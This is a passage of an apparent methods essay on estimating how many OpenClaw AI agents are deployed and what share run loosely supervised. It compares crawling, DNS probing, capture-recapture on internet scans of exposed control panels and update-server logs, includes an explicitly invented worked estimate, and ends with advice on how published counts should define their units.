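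Protocols for communication between agents would help a crawler only a little. Under Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, an agent can publish a "card" with its address and abilities. The card describes only that agent and has no standard field for other agents it communicates with. A crawler could read the cards in a public directory, but it would find only agents whose operators wanted strangers to find them. It would miss those agents' private contacts and any agents that use no such protocol.

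OpenClaw does announce itself in one place, the local network. *Moltbot Unmasked*, by the internet-scanning company Modat, found installations broadcasting their host names and port numbers through multicast DNS (mDNS), which devices use to find each other. A company could use these broadcasts to look for agents in its own offices. But each broadcast describes the machine that sent it, so it does not reveal other agents.

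Crawling works better on a platform where agents meet, as De Marzo and colleagues' study of Moltbook showed. The crawler reads the platform's pages instead of peer lists and counts the active accounts there.

### A domain name that agents look up

To count agents, DNS probing needs a domain name that only agents look up. The security company CrowdStrike detects OpenClaw on its customers' computers partly from lookups of openclaw.ai, according to its *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent*. But openclaw.ai is also the project's website, so anyone who visits it to read about the software produces the same lookup. The domain names of model services are worse, because every chatbot and many other programs look them up too.

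The name of OpenClaw's update server is more specific. Some lookups may come from people reading the usage statistics the project also publishes there, but most should come from installations. Each installation connects about once a day, so researchers would not have to guess the rate per host.

A rate this low makes small groups slow to measure. Suppose 24 installations use the same resolver and together make one lookup an hour on average. If the resolver keeps its copy of the record for five minutes, and the next lookup comes an average of an hour after the copy expires, each cycle takes 65 minutes on average. Collecting 100 of these gaps, enough for a margin of about 20%, would take four and a half days. With only one installation, it would take 100 days.

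The low rate helps with large resolvers because the gaps stay long enough to measure. Even a mean gap of one second would correspond to 86,400 installations. The estimate would still miss installations with the update check switched off and those behind the many resolvers that do not answer outside queries. DNS probing could therefore provide an independent check on a total that OpenClaw published, but it would be a poor substitute for that total.

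### Capture-recapture and the OpenClaw scans

In early 2026, several companies scanned the internet for OpenClaw control panels, the web pages where owners manage their agents. These scans look well suited to capture-recapture because different companies searched for the same software at nearly the same time.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, from early February, reports more than 40,000 after the first 24 hours of scanning. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the exact count as 40,214 installations on 28,663 IP addresses, an average of 1.4 per address.

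The Lincoln-Petersen formula also needs the number of hosts on both lists, and neither company's announcement gives it. If every installation that Censys found had its own address, the estimate would depend on the overlap as follows:

| Addresses on both lists (assumed) | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | 31,000 |
| 10,000 | 62,000 |
| 5,000 | 124,000 |

The two published totals are compatible with all three rows, so the companies would have to compare their lists address by address to find out which row is correct.

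Even with the overlap, the scans would break several of the formula's assumptions. OpenClaw was spreading so fast that Censys saw the number of exposed installations grow from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week, so many hosts on SecurityScorecard's list may not have existed when Censys scanned. The formula would still be valid if hosts were only added between scans, but some owners were also removing the software after trying it for a few days.

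The companies also identified OpenClaw panels in different ways. Censys searched for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", after the software's earlier names. SecurityScorecard used the panel's browser icon, security certificates and domain names, according to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026). By then 22% of the panels had the title "OpenClaw Control", which the Censys search would not have matched. Leaving out the new title hardly mattered on 31 January, one day after the name changed, but repeating the search later would have missed a growing share of the panels.

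Modat's study comes closer to a usable test because it compared two ways of finding the software between 26 and 28 January. It found 1,487 hosts through mDNS announcements that were reachable from the internet, and 635 accessible control panels through a separate search. Of the 1,487 hosts, 88 had an accessible panel. If all 88 were also among the 635, the estimate is:

N = 1,487 × 635 ÷ 88 = about 10,700

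This estimate is more than five times the 2,034 different hosts on the two lists. However, Modat does not say whether the 88 were among the 635, and only 66 of the 88 had both services reachable at the same time. An overlap of 66 would raise the estimate to 14,300. A server without a firewall is also likely to expose both services, which makes the estimate too low. At least one of the panels was a honeypot, a decoy set up to attract attackers.

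The bigger problem is that scans cannot find agents that are not exposed. OpenClaw normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Censys notes that many owners reportedly reach theirs through Cloudflare Tunnels, which avoid opening the panel to the internet, and that no public figures show how many do so. Even among Modat's 1,487 hosts, which were detectable in another way, 94% had no accessible panel. Even a perfect capture-recapture estimate from these scans would count only carelessly configured installations. It might include few of the agents on home laptops behind NAT, however little their owners supervise them.

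Two services that agents log in to could produce better lists, but they would have to find the overlap without revealing their customers to each other. *Distributed Privacy-Aware User Counting*, by Tschorsch and Scheuermann, considers a similar problem for the Tor network, where several operators want to know how many different users they have in total without exchanging identities.

One common technique uses a table with many empty cells. Each service applies the same secret hash function to every customer's e-mail address and marks the cell whose number comes out. A customer of both services marks the same cell in both tables. The services then merge the tables and estimate the number of different customers from the share of cells that are still empty:

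different customers = −(number of cells) × ln(share of cells empty)

Suppose the services have 30,000 and 20,000 customers who run agents, and 64.4% of the 100,000 cells in the merged table are empty. The formula gives 44,000 different customers, so 6,000 must use both services. Capture-recapture would estimate the total number of owners as 30,000 × 20,000 ÷ 6,000, or 100,000. This estimate would be too high if customers of one service were less likely than other owners to use the other service. The method counts owners rather than agents because an agent usually has no identifier that both services share.

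### A worked estimate with invented inputs

The most promising approach combines an update server with a correction for what its log misses. All inputs in this example are invented. Suppose a framework's update server, unlike OpenClaw's, stores IP addresses. In one week it logs 80,000 addresses from home connections, where providers reassign them daily, and 10,000 addresses of rented servers, which keep theirs for 90 days. CARDCount's formula gives:

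home hosts = 80,000 × 1 ÷ (1 + 7) = 10,000

server hosts = 10,000 × 90 ÷ (90 + 7) = about 9,280

The two groups contain almost the same number of hosts, about 19,280 in total, although home connections account for eight times as many addresses. If a survey of owners finds an average of 1.5 agents per host, these hosts run about 28,900 agents.

The update server misses some hosts because their owners disable the update check or company firewalls block it. If the server covers 60% of hosts, and the rest run as many agents per host on average, the total is 28,900 ÷ 0.6, or about 48,000 agents. The total would be about 72,000 at 40% coverage and about 36,000 at 80%.

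The log isn't enough to tell which of these is right, so estimating the coverage requires another source of data. Companies with software that inventories their computers could check how many OpenClaw installations have the update check enabled. That would give a good figure for office computers, but not necessarily for home computers, which nobody inventories.

The estimate also depends on how long home addresses last. At 60% coverage, it rises from 48,000 to 68,000 if they last two days and falls to 37,000 if they last 12 hours. Combining these errors with the uncertainty about coverage widens the range to between 27,000 and 101,000. NAT also causes undercounting, because two hosts in the same home count as one unless the survey includes a question about agents per internet connection.

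The estimate also assumes that the same hosts were present all week. If many people installed the framework, tried it for a day and removed it, the result would fall between the live population and the week's footprint, as it did for Hajime and Mirai. A server that counted marked requests, as Fedora's does, would avoid both this problem and the uncertainty about addresses. That would leave only the number of agents per host and the coverage to estimate.

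### The share that is loosely supervised

None of the inputs in this estimate concerns supervision. If 20% of the 48,000 agents were loosely supervised, the count would be 9,600, and at 60% it would be 28,800. This uncertainty is larger than the uncertainty from coverage, and a bigger or better log would not reduce it.

A framework's settings offer some evidence of how closely people supervise its agents. According to the analysis of SecurityScorecard's report, OpenClaw by default prompts a person for confirmation before it runs commands. A developer could add a field to the update check that shows whether the owner has turned this prompt off, and publish only the totals. The setting would be an imperfect measure of supervision, because an owner may click "approve" without reading, or turn approvals off but read a full log every evening.

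OpenClaw's existing feature statistics would not be a fair sample of loosely supervised agents. Participation is voluntary, the setup program preselects "No thanks", and installations set up by a script take part only if someone enables the statistics later. Scripted installations are probably more likely than others to run unattended, so the statistics would tend to leave out the agents that matter most for this count.

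The same bias can affect the update log itself. Suppose half of the 48,000 agents are loosely supervised, and the log covers 40% of these but 80% of the rest. It would contain 9,600 loosely supervised agents and 19,200 others. Overall coverage is still 60%, so the estimate of the total is correct. But a researcher who correctly identified the supervision status of every agent in the log would conclude that 33% were loosely supervised instead of 50%.

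A random sample of owners who run the framework would be more useful, if it included owners whose installations never contact the server. Interviewers could ask which actions need approval and when someone last read the agent's log. In a sample of 400 owners who each run one agent, an estimate that 30% of the agents are loosely supervised would have a margin of sampling error of about 4.5 percentage points. Asking to see the settings and a few days of logs would reduce the error from owners who overstate how closely they supervise their agents.

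### What a published count should state

Later figures from OpenClaw scans circulated without their definitions and differed widely. On 12 February, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reported that SecurityScorecard's count had passed 135,000, far above figures published the same day. In late March, Claw Times carried a VentureBeat interview in which a security executive, Etay Maor, looked up the current number on Censys and read out "almost half a million". A few days later, *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reported 63,070, also from a Censys search.

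| Date (2026) | Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Panels with either of two titles |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | Exposed installations |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | 28,663 | IP addresses with exposed panels |
| 12 February | SecurityScorecard, reported by Constantinescu | over 135,000 | Internet-facing installations |
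| Late March | Maor, reported by Claw Times | almost 500,000 | Internet-facing installations |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Live installations on four ports |

The last two figures come from the same company's data but differ by a factor of about eight. CyberDesserts publishes its search terms, which limit the count to four port numbers and to hosts that Censys had scanned since 30 March. A search without these limits could have included old records, other ports or pages that merely mention OpenClaw. Nobody can tell which of these explains the gap without Maor's search terms. *ASTELD* (2026) nevertheless repeats the 500,000 figure as the number of internet-facing installations.

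Anyone who publishes a count should therefore first define the unit. SecurityScorecard's scan can be reported as 40,214 or 28,663, depending on the unit, but neither figure is a number of agents, since one installation can run several. Publishers should also specify whether the helpers that an agent starts count separately.

The counting period matters just as much. The security company Bitsight scanned for OpenClaw every day from 27 January to 8 February. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, reports more than 30,000 different installations over those 13 days and separately charts the smaller number online each day. Readers can then distinguish the footprint (all installations seen over the period) from something close to the live population (those online at the same time).

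A description of the observation point should include who collected the data, the exact search terms or log entries used, and which members the method could not detect. Bitsight's daily scan, for example, checked only OpenClaw's default port, so it could not find instances on other ports. CyberDesserts writes that searching for hosts that name the software in their replies can find 1,000 times fewer hosts than searching for the software's technical characteristics.

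Measuring a trend requires repeated counts with the same method and coverage. CyberDesserts compares its count of 63,070 exposed installations with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and concludes that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks. Some owners probably secured their installations, but two companies using different scanners and search terms could have found such a difference even if nothing had changed.

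A published estimate should include the raw numbers and the corrections, so that others can replace any assumption they doubt. In the worked example, these would be the 90,000 addresses, the two address durations, the 1.5 agents per host and the 60% coverage. The estimate's range should reflect the uncertainty in all of these, not just sampling variation, and the loosely supervised share should have its own range.

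A defensible announcement for the invented framework might read: "In the week of 7 to 13 September, owners ran an estimated 48,000 agents on this framework, not counting helpers. The plausible range is 27,000 to 101,000. We started with 90,000 addresses in our update server's log and corrected for address reassignment, agents per host and an assumed coverage of 60%. We have not measured how many of these agents were loosely supervised."
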